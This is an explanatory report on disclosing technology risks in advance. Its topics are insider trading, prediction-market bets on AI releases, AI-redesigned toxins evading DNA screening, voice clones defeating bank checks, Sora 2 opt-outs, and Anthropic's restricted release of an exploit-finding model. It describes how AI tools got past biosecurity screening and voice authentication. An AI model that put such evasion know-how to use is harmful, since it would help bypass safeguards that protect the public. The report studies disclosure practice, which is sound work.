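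To estimate the profits, the researchers assumed that informed traders bought or sold at the average price in the last half hour before publication and closed their positions within a minute of it. The estimated profits were about $95 million on shares and $89 million on bonds over the whole period, or roughly $29 million a year in total. Because one trader's gain on a futures contract is another's loss, these profits came from less well informed traders.

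Kurov and his colleagues also asked each organisation how it released its figures. Their list gives these totals for the 20 announcements that moved prices:

| How the organisation released the figure | Announcements | With drift |
|---|---|---|
| Published to everyone at once | 4 | 2 |
| Showed it first to journalists in a locked room | 13 | 5 |
| Sent it first to journalists under embargo | 3 | 2 |

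The raw counts are largely inconclusive. After allowing for whether an organisation had to follow the federal government's security rules, drift in share prices was about twice as large for figures released under a simple embargo, but that result rests on three announcements. Share prices also drifted for half of the announcements that nobody outside received early, which leaks from early recipients cannot explain.

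Some traders may simply forecast better than the professionals. They can buy private data on card spending or collect prices from online shops every day. Kurov and colleagues found that one such daily price index helped predict surprises in official inflation, although the inflation figure was not among those preceded by a drift. They did not settle what caused the American drift, so their profit estimate may include money earned through honest research.

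Governments have responded differently to this evidence. In December 2017, Germany's statistics agency stopped giving journalists early access to figures after the Wall Street Journal published a similar analysis of German data, according to Royal Holloway's *Documenting information leakages*. In 2020, officials in countries including Canada, Australia, France and the United States still had early access.

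### Regulation FD

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), an American securities rule, requires a company that gives certain investors important unpublished news about itself to give it to everyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2000, when companies often briefed favoured analysts in private. A company that shares such news deliberately must publish it at the same time. If an executive lets it slip, the company must publish it promptly, which normally means within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later.

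The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, which includes most American companies with listed shares. It doesn't apply to private companies, governments or most foreign companies. It covers what senior officials and investor-relations staff tell brokers, fund managers and shareholders who are likely to trade. A company can speak privately to its customers, its suppliers, the press or a government agency in the ordinary course of business, and it can brief an investor who expressly agrees to keep the news secret.

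Anthropic was still private when it gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, so Regulation FD did not apply to it. By 1 December its shares had a Nasdaq ticker (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*), and the rule now applies to Anthropic as well as to Google and Microsoft. It would not stop a listed developer from warning a school district or a court, and the developer could warn a bank that signed a confidentiality agreement. A private call to a fund manager about a forthcoming model would be risky without such an agreement.

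Regulation FD covers only a company's news about itself, but an AI release can matter more to the firms it competes with or makes obsolete than to its developer. Shares in security companies, for example, fell after news of Mythos leaked. A developer that privately describes a new model to one bank has no duty under the rule to tell those firms' shareholders.

Publishing everything to everyone at once, as the ONS now does, would remove the advantage but also the head start that defenders need. Pullinger's test, which weighs public benefit against lost trust, can give a different answer here because a bank with early access can repair its systems, while a minister with an early inflation figure can only prepare a response. The ONS exceptions suggest a compromise in which a developer gives early information only to those who need it to act, and publishes their names. Anthropic named its main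 Mythos partners, but only after many of them had started using the model.

### Betting on release dates

People can now also bet directly on an AI release through prediction markets such as Polymarket, which sell contracts that pay out if, for example, a company launches a product by a given date. In 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using its confidential information in connection with such markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes WIRED's report, in which a spokeswoman said company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

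Polymarket's trades are public, though the traders use pseudonyms. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, many of them tied to the release dates of OpenAI products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Unusual Whales looked for new accounts that made large bets, which is a reasonable way to find insiders but will also flag some outsiders who guessed correctly. No one has shown publicly that those 13 accounts belonged to insiders.

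American prosecutors have brought one case against an employee of a large AI developer, but it did not concern an AI release. On 27 May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). Google put him on leave and cooperated with the investigation. It told OPB that he had found the material with a tool "available to all employees" (*DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026).

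Other companies have begun to tighten their rules on prediction markets. Apple restricted its staff's use of them in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). In *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), Debevoise urged companies to check that their trading policies cover these markets.

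These cases involve developers' own employees, not institutions that received advance notice, but they should change how developers think about even the least detailed warnings. If a developer tells a school only that a new model will arrive on 3 March, the warning is of almost no use to a criminal, but anyone in the school office with a Polymarket account could make thousands of dollars by betting on the date.

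### What insider-trading law covers

American insider trading law mainly punishes people who trade in breach of a duty, either to a company's shareholders or to whoever trusted them with the information. Trading on better information than other people have is not in itself illegal. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1997 that people can be liable for breaching a duty to the source of the information, in a case about a lawyer who bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over.

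Shares and prediction markets fall under different laws. The SEC polices trading in shares, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates contracts on events as derivatives, which is why The Next Web (2026) described the Google case as legally novel. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges are subject to the Commodity Exchange Act, one of the laws prosecutors used against Spagnuolo.

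For an AI release, the likely position is this:

| Who trades before the release | Does American law forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A developer's employee who bets against a rival's or a security company's shares | Very probably, because the information belongs to the employer |
| A developer's employee who bets on the release date | Probably, though courts have little experience of such cases |
| A recipient who promised to keep the news secret | Probably, and more clearly if the recipient also promised not to trade |
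| A recipient who made no promise and owes the developer no other duty | Probably not |
| The developer itself, trading other companies' shares on its own plans | Generally not |
| Someone who works out the date from public clues | No |

The first row has some support from a 2024 trial, in which a California jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for buying options in another drug company after learning that his employer was about to be acquired. He appealed. His employer's policy expressly barred staff from using its information to trade in other companies' securities, so a developer with a vaguer policy might have a weaker case.

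An AI developer that knows its next model will hurt a competitor can usually bet against that competitor's shares, because it is not betraying anyone's confidence. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this, but one that did would have a financial reason not to warn affected institutions.

A promise of secrecy may not bar a recipient from trading. The SEC sued the investor Mark Cuban for selling his shares in an internet company after he heard privately about a planned share sale. A judge dismissed the case in 2009, reasoning that someone who agrees to keep information secret has not necessarily agreed to refrain from trading on it. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A developer can avoid that argument by explicitly forbidding recipients and their staff, in its embargo agreement, to trade or bet on the news before it is public.

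## DNA synthesis companies and AI protein design

A group led by Microsoft found a software weakness that could have helped someone obtain the genes for a poison. Starting in October 2023, the group kept it secret for ten months while software makers repaired it. The group modelled its work on coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security.

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, which ships it within days. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to screen the order for resemblances to known toxins and dangerous viruses. Since 2010 they have had a trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree on common screening practices. It has 40 or more members in ten countries, including direct competitors.

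AI tools can now redesign a protein so that screening software doesn't recognize it, though it may still work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether free, public tools could do this to a toxin and whether screening would detect the result. Wittmann produced thousands of variants of the poison ricin, all only as computer files.

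### Who heard, and when

Horvitz first approached the heads of two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Their screening software missed the variants. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported that at the workshop he showed the results to a White House biosecurity official, who told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

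Horvitz then consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up an emergency response team of the kind that handles software flaws. Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked the others whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. This rule is sensible for choosing experts but less useful for deciding when to warn dozens of DNA companies, which needed the fix whether or not they could have repeated the experiment.

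| Date | Step | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Twist and IDT test the ricin variants, and their software misses them | Microsoft, the two companies, some officials and workshop guests |
| A week or two later | The main screening tools get a fix for ricin | Makers of the screening software |
| About July 2024 | The team presents the weakness and a broader fix to the IGSC | The consortium's members |
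| December 2024 | The first paper appears, without the most sensitive details | The public |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study | The public, with some data available only on application |

Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the first fix came quickly but covered only ricin. To see whether the fixes would work more widely, the team extended the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. That took until the following summer, and the consortium's other members then received the warning and the fix together. James Diggans, who chairs the IGSC and runs biosecurity at Twist, said the members were grateful that the team had kept the problem quiet until it had a fix.

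CERT/CC's calculation of leak risk supports the decision to tell the full membership last. The study's twelve authors came from eight organisations. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of leaking each month, the chance of at least one leak in ten months was about 8%. With 40 organisations, it would have been 33%. The 8% figure is somewhat low because officials also knew, but there is no public sign of a leak.

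Ten months is much longer than Project Zero's usual 90 days. The team had more time because few people seem to be trying to order dangerous proteins. Diggans put the number at "close to zero" in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

### What the software caught

The full test set contained roughly 76,000 designs. Before the updates, the screening tools flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their natural forms, but results for the redesigned versions varied widely. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reported that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, and that detection of ricin variants sometimes fell to zero. After the updates, the tools flagged 72% on average.

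The 97% that Microsoft usually cites comes from *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. It is an average for only the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working. Comparing it with the earlier 23% would be misleading, because that figure covers good and bad designs alike.

The updated tools still missed about 3% of the most worrying designs and more than a quarter of all designs. Many in that larger group would probably do nothing if made, so missing them matters less. But the team made none of the proteins, and nobody knows how many would be poisonous. A later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to keep a protein working while also getting it past updated software.

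Better screening software doesn't help at a company that doesn't screen its orders, and some don't. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. The estimate assumes buyers can't tell which companies screen. A public list of the companies that don't would embarrass them into starting, but until they did, it would also show a would-be poisoner where to order.

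Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, objected more broadly that attention to software flaws could distract from a larger danger, secret weapons programmes run by states. Governments can have their own laboratories, so they would not need to order DNA from companies such as Twist.

### Publishing the study

Repairing the software for ricin took a week or two, but by Wittmann's account the team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to publish and how. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some said researchers should never share such findings because misuse could be catastrophic, while others said nobody could build defences without the findings.

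The team first sent *Science* a version without the sensitive details. The journal rejected it as too vague for anyone to reproduce, and its reviewers asked for some of the missing details. The team then offered to give the withheld material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva.

IBBIS holds the redesigned sequences, a record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code, and assigns each a different level of risk. Under the process described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said on the podcast that rejected applicants would get the reasons and could contest them.

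Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and provide for a successor if IBBIS closes. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

The best argument for the arrangement is that other scientists can check the work. Without it, *Science* would have had to choose between a paper that nobody could reproduce and a public file of redesigned toxins. Alexanian said the team decided what to withhold by asking how much each item would add to the risk, given that the design tools were already free to anyone. It ended up publishing much more in 2025 than it had in 2024. The data also helped persuade people. Scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told Alexanian in January 2025 that the first paper convinced them more than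 earlier warnings, many of which had contained little data.

Advocates of openness can object that IBBIS, which handles applications to see the withheld data, is not fully independent. Its technical lead co-authored the study, and Microsoft, which led the study, funds the access scheme. Non-disclosure terms might also limit what a critic could publish after seeing the data. Nobody seems to have accused IBBIS of abusing its position, but a committee whose members were chosen by someone else would be easier to trust.

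Advocates of secrecy can object that one careless or dishonest applicant is enough to make the data public for good. How much protection the vetting provides is also uncertain. It mainly stops people who can make something from a DNA order but can't run the public design tools, since anyone who can run those tools doesn't need IBBIS's files. That group will shrink as AI makes scientific software easier to run. Alexanian claimed only that each item might make a wrongdoer's life somewhat easier.

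The arrangement still seems better than either alternative, because honest researchers only have to fill out an application form. It would be harder to defend if IBBIS took months to answer or turned away scientists from less famous institutions.

### Why the software model worked

The team could show the companies exactly what was wrong, and Twist and IDT saw the failure when they ran the variants through their own software. The fix was also an ordinary software update, which required no new law or retraining of thousands of staff.

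The team had few people to warn, because a small number of companies in a few countries dominate complex gene synthesis and the team tested only four screening tools. Several toolmakers joined the project and became co-authors, so the people who received the first warnings also wrote the fixes. The team could reach everyone else through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which rival companies already trusted and whose chairman was on the team. By comparison, the Log4j warning had to reach well over a thousand vendors.

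Alexanian pointed out that a biological design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so checking DNA orders can stop many kinds of misuse at one point. Essays written by ChatGPT could be misused without a similar production step.

But nobody in this case had to delay a release, because the protein design tools were already public when Horvitz asked his question. That also meant the team couldn't know whether someone else had already noticed the same weakness. The case is good evidence that a well-organised industry can respond quickly to a private warning, but not that a developer would postpone a product while the recipients prepared, which is the main burden of advance notice.

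Alexanian said IBBIS was trying to set up ways for AI developers to warn the people who must respond to a discovery before publishing it. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, would go further and build protections into the design tools. Wittmann is sceptical of relying on the models for protection, because a tool that can design useful proteins can also design harmful ones, and no one can recognise a harmful one by looking at it. He prefers several layers of checks around the tools.

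*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a January 2026 NTI paper by Carter, proposes a form of vetted access to the tools themselves. If developers adopted it, they could again stage releases, and screening companies could be among the first to use a new tool. Developers could not recall tools that people have already downloaded.

### Repeating the exercise in 2026

Diggans said in 2025 that he would like a study like this every six months, because the design tools it had used were already two years old. The same team published a follow-up in July 2026. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave the four updated tools a harder test, with the redesigned sequences broken into short pieces. Two tools did well without any changes and exceeded US government guidance. The other two did better after upgrades. IBBIS again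 holds the data.

This only partly answered Diggans, because the follow-up reused designs from the original study, and only those that at least three of the four tools had already caught when they were whole. It therefore tested the software against a new tactic but not newer AI. Wittmann and colleagues expect current screening methods to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles, but they say none is ready for use.

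The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, now supports regular testing of screening in general. Companies label 1,000 sequences and submit their answers for scoring. As of July 2026, NIST reported that the median provider had caught 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, just above the pass mark of 95%. Companies that volunteer for such a test are probably better than average at screening.

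*Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) describes the work of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which grew out of the IGSC and maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences. SBRC members have taken part in several coordinated responses, including those to the Microsoft study and to a study of toxins led by a group at BGU. The members found that a weakness in one screening tool often exists in the others too, so warning a single toolmaker would leave the rest exposed. The SBRC has written data-sharing agreements based on those used in computer security and is setting up a permanent working group to connect people who find weaknesses with people who maintain the tools.

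Companies that don't screen remain outside this system, and in the United States screening is still voluntary. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make it compulsory. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for the same thing in a letter published by GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026). NTI notes that analysts are concerned that the bill relies on checking for similarity to known sequences, the method that the redesigned proteins got past in 2023.

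The new coordinator's finances are also precarious. Microsoft's endowment pays for vetted access to its own data, but the SBRC has been seeking between $162,500 and $539,800 in donations to keep operating for another year.

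## Banks and voice cloning, film studios and Sora 2

Unlike the makers of DNA screening software, who learned of its weakness privately, banks heard about voice cloning in public. In March 2024 OpenAI urged them to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, but some large banks still accepted it two years later. In September 2025 OpenAI privately warned talent agencies and film studios that its new video generator, Sora 2, could show their characters unless they objected.

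### Why banks trusted voices

A bank that uses voice authentication records a customer speaking and stores measurements of the voice, known as a voiceprint. When someone later phones and claims to be that customer, software compares the caller's voice with the voiceprint. According to HSBC's *Voice ID*, an undated page for British customers, the bank's software checks more than 100 traits while the caller repeats a short phrase.

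HSBC UK (2021) credited this system with stopping almost £249 million of attempted fraud in one year, or about £89 for each of the 2.8 million active customers who used it. The bank's figure includes some attempts that another kind of check would have stopped, but it helps explain why a bank would hesitate to give up the system.

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, got past the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He uploaded five minutes of speech to a free service from ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, and adjusted the generated voice until it fooled the bank's software.

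### OpenAI's open warning

OpenAI had by then built a similar tool, Voice Engine, which needs only 15 seconds of recorded speech. It began testing the tool privately with a few partners in late 2023. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI described the tool's capabilities in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* and said it would not release it widely for the time being. PYMNTS reported that the company had scaled back its plans after hearing from policymakers, educators and others. OpenAI's post ended with four steps it wanted society to take, starting with phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts.

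Like Project Zero's early announcements, this public warning could not leak and favoured nobody. OpenAI also knew exactly which practice was at risk. Unlike Project Zero, it set no deadline. It hadn't decided whether it would ever release Voice Engine, and it told people to prepare either way, since others could build the same thing.

Bankers already knew about the danger. A month before OpenAI's post, ABA Banking Journal (2024), the American banks' trade magazine, had reported that one minute of recorded speech was enough for a convincing copy, and that senators had asked leading financial institutions how they planned to respond. OpenAI's post differed in that it gave a shorter recording time and came from a famous company.

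OpenAI did not offer banks the tool itself. The partners it named were an education company, a video firm, a maker of software for health workers, an app for people who cannot speak, and a neuroscience institute. If a large bank's fraud team had run Voice Engine against the bank's phone system, it could have seen the voice check fail, as Twist and IDT saw their own checks fail on the ricin variants. Two years later, some banks got this kind of early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

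OpenAI could also have reached banks through the companies that sell voice authentication. The largest, Nuance, had 80% to 90% of the market when Microsoft bought it in 2022, according to *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025). Microsoft is a major backer of OpenAI, so a private demonstration would have been easy to arrange and might have reached more banks than the post did.

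### What banks did about it

Nobody seems to have counted how many banks dropped voice checks because of OpenAI's warning. The nearest evidence is a survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025, a year after the post. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reported that a third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for them, and 20% had no formal plan. These answers cover all kinds of deepfakes, so the share that changed its voice checks must be smaller.

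At least one bank did the opposite. Within weeks of OpenAI's post, Bank of Ireland announced that it would add voice authentication as part of an investment of more than €34 million in its phone and customer systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. The bank expected the change to improve protection against fraud.

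Most of the bankers and analysts who spoke to American Banker wanted to keep biometrics and add other checks, such as a PIN, a security question or software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank said the principles of checking identity had not changed. This is a reasonable answer to OpenAI if the bank actually requires a second proof, but a weak one if that proof is an account number or a date of birth, which criminals can often buy.

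The technology companies that sell voice checks pulled back faster. In May 2025 Amazon announced it would end support for its voice authentication product, and by July Google had removed its own from its website. Matt Smallman, a consultant who advises call centres, told Mitchell that both were marginal products and that the risk to the companies' reputations grew as fake speech became harder to detect. A supplier that withdraws a product gives its customers a fixed date, which OpenAI's warning did not. But Smallman said these products lacked features the biggest banks needed, so the withdrawals probably affected few of those banks.

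### Altman at the Federal Reserve

On 22 July 2025, 480 days after OpenAI's post, Sam Altman spoke to hundreds of regulators and bank executives at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. He said he was terrified that some institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint to authorize large transfers. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing" and said AI had "fully defeated" the method, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*. He predicted a fraud crisis "very, very soon" and expected fake video calls to follow. He thought OpenAI's decision not to release its own tool offered little protection because "some bad actor" would release one.

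In fact, reputable companies had been selling voice cloning for more than two years. Michelle Bowman, the Fed governor interviewing him, replied that the Fed and OpenAI might think about "partnering" on the problem, but announced no rule or deadline.

Altman was right that institutions still accepted voiceprints, and they continued to. PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* listed the large American retirement and investment firms TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower as users of voice checks in 2026. TIAA's customers can use a voiceprint when they call to transfer funds. The company said it had kept improving the system since 2016 to deal with AI-generated voices, and that trained staff monitored calls for unusual activity.

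In Britain, Halifax still used voice recognition in November 2025 (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6253088*). Around the start of 2026, another ombudsman rejected a complaint about Voice ID at first direct, an HSBC brand, reasoning that a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN" (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-5929733*). Cox had used a clone of his own voice on Lloyds almost three years earlier. The ombudsman had either missed the warnings or preferred the bank's confidential explanation.

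Some of the banks' web pages are just as confident. HSBC tells customers that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice", and Fidelity calls its system "a very strong level of security". Neither page is dated, so the wording may be old, but it does not mention the risk to customers who read it today. Charles Schwab lists voice cloning among common AI scams, while its *Schwab voice ID Service* page offers customers the phrase "my voice is my password".

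It is harder to judge whether AI has "fully defeated" voiceprints. Journalists have got past the checks, but banks rarely publish their losses, and suppliers such as Pindrop sell software that looks for traces of synthetic speech. Smallman thinks criminals do more damage by phoning customers and tricking them into revealing passwords or approving payments. Dropping voiceprints would not stop that, and returning to security questions might make it easier. So banks that didn't follow OpenAI's advice were not always negligent, although it's hard to defend telling customers that nobody can copy a voice.

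OpenAI eventually started selling voice cloning. By 2026 it offered custom voices to "eligible customers" who contacted its sales team, according to its developer documentation. It also required a separate recording in which the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned.

### The notice about Sora 2

Eighteen months after warning banks, OpenAI was about to release Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound from a written description, and an app for sharing them. On Monday 29 September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had begun notifying talent agencies and studios "over the past week", according to Reuters reporter Babu. OpenAI released Sora 2 the next day, so the earliest recipients had about eight days' notice and others probably had less. OpenAI's staff had been using the app since the previous week.

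At least one major agency heard of the plan by rumour and had to contact OpenAI itself. *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* (Cho, 2025) reports an executive's account of what followed. OpenAI's team spoke warmly of an opt-in system, in which nobody could use a client's work or face without permission. The agency then learned from others that OpenAI had told some of them that both characters and faces would need permission, and told others the opposite. The executive called the company "purposely misleading". However, the account comes from one unnamed person on the other side of the argument, and haste could also explain the contradictions.

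Under the launch policy, Sora 2 would not show recognisable public figures without their permission, but it could show copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. Owners had to either ask OpenAI to block particular characters or report particular videos, and could not opt out of everything at once, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), a note from a Harvard law journal. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI told agency heads each client would have to opt out individually, and that the company had no streamlined process or dedicated staff to handle the requests.

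Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI. Protecting those characters in September would have required a separate request for each one within about a week.

The press reports mention notices only to agencies and studios. An independent cartoonist or a small games company probably learned about Sora 2 from the Journal's article, one day before the release. The leak made the process slightly fairer because it gave everyone else information the large firms already had.

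### The dispute and OpenAI's retreat

MPR News (2025) reported that users immediately made videos of famous characters, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. The agency WME told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out, although OpenAI had said it would not accept blanket requests. Most of those clients are performers, whom the policy was already supposed to protect, so WME either hadn't understood the policy or didn't trust it. CAA, a rival agency, said that "control, permission for use, and compensation" were fundamental rights (eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*). Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits in particular cases (The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025)).

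On 3 October, three days after the release, Altman promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", according to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*. He said many owners were excited by "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how people could use their characters, "including not at all". The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, still complained on 6 October about videos that infringed its members' films.

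By 20 October OpenAI had joined the talent agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in supporting the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would protect performers against unauthorised digital copies. This settled part of the dispute over faces and voices, but the bill does not cover cartoon characters.

OpenAI retreated after the app had benefited from the original policy. Sora rose to the top of the App Store in its first days, which Futurism attributes to the famous characters users could put in their videos. Controls added later could not undo the use of the owners' characters in that first week.

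### What became of Sora

In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year deal under which Disney would let Sora users make videos with its characters and would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Roytburg (2025) presented the deal as a truce in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*.

The deal never closed. On the evening of 23 March 2026, teams from both companies met to work on a Sora project, and 30 minutes after the meeting Disney's team heard that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026). Someone familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull". OpenAI told the public the next day, and some of the Sora team found out only that morning. Sora used a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on coding tools and business customers.

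OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives closing dates of 26 April for the app and 24 September for the service that let other companies build on Sora. App users therefore had 33 days' notice, and developers had about six months. Both groups had more time to prepare than the studios had before Sora's release.

*OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, published by The Information in October 2026, reported on talks to pass Sora to a start-up, which may bring it back. According to 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of the report, the founders are the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and Dropbox's former finance chief Sujay Jaswa. They want to sell Sora to film-makers as a professional tool. The two sides have not agreed terms, and it is unclear whether the opt-outs that agencies and studios sent to OpenAI would still apply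 under a new owner.

### Can notice replace consent?

A bank that ignored OpenAI's 2024 post lost only the chance to prepare, since criminals could clone voices anyway. But a studio that ignored the Sora notice left its characters available to anyone with the app, because OpenAI treated silence as permission.

Both warnings gave the recipients work to do, and a bank could fairly complain about having to replace a useful system because of technology it had no part in making. But OpenAI could not have removed the danger to banks by itself, since ElevenLabs and others already sold voice cloning. OpenAI could have removed most of the studios' problem by blocking well-known characters until their owners gave permission, which was already its policy for well-known people.

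A serious argument for an opt-out rule is that nobody can ask every copyright owner in the world, and if most would agree, waiting for each answer would block a lot of harmless use. European law already has a version of this rule for AI training, and in 2024 Sony Music and Warner Music used it to opt out their whole catalogues, according to Music Business Worldwide. Sora 2 differed in that OpenAI, which wanted the material, set the rule itself and made owners refuse piece by piece. Under the European law, an owner can refuse for everything in one letter.

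The argument is also strongest for small owners, who are the hardest to find, but they were the least likely to have received a notice, so their silence is poor evidence that they agreed. Studios are easy to find, and the Disney deal suggests that at least one was willing to agree once OpenAI negotiated with it.

Consent requires that the owner understand the proposal, be able to refuse easily, and actually agree. OpenAI's notice fell short on the first two, because agencies heard contradictory accounts and had to object client by client. More time and a better form would have fixed both problems, but an owner's silence would still not have been agreement, whether the deadline was eight days or 90.

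Notice is enough only when the recipient has no right to refuse. Banks and schools had no veto over voice cloning or ChatGPT, so developers could offer them only information and time. Copyright owners generally have a right to refuse, subject to exceptions such as fair use that courts are still applying to AI. Advance notice would have been useful to them as the start of a negotiation. OpenAI could have written to the studios in the summer of 2025, kept their characters out of Sora 2 at launch, and added each one when its owner agreed.

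## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

OpenAI gave Hollywood studios about a week to object to Sora 2. Six months later, Anthropic went much further with Project Glasswing, paying for its partners to use Claude Mythos Preview and trying to keep the model from everyone else while the partners repaired their software. The project is the fullest attempt so far to give defenders a head start on an AI system.

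### Why Anthropic held the model back

Few people are good at both finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview did both better than all but the most skilled people, usually without human guidance, and described three sets of flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

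The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations.

An unnamed source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos Preview found more flaws than its predecessors even with weaker instructions. That helps unskilled criminals as much as it helps small companies without security specialists.

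Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level of capability before long, and feared that some would be less careful. It therefore decided to let the people who maintain important software use the model first to search that software for vulnerabilities.

### What the recipients got

Anthropic promised the first group of about fifty organisations up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source software. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

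Anthropic offered about 25 times as much in credits as in cash. The split looks lopsided in hindsight, because the project soon ran short of people to check and repair flaws rather than computing to find them. Credits can pay for a model to write repairs, and many partners now use Mythos Preview that way, but a volunteer still has to review each repair before accepting it.

On 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations across more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not list those requirements, so organisations that were left out could not tell from it what they lacked.

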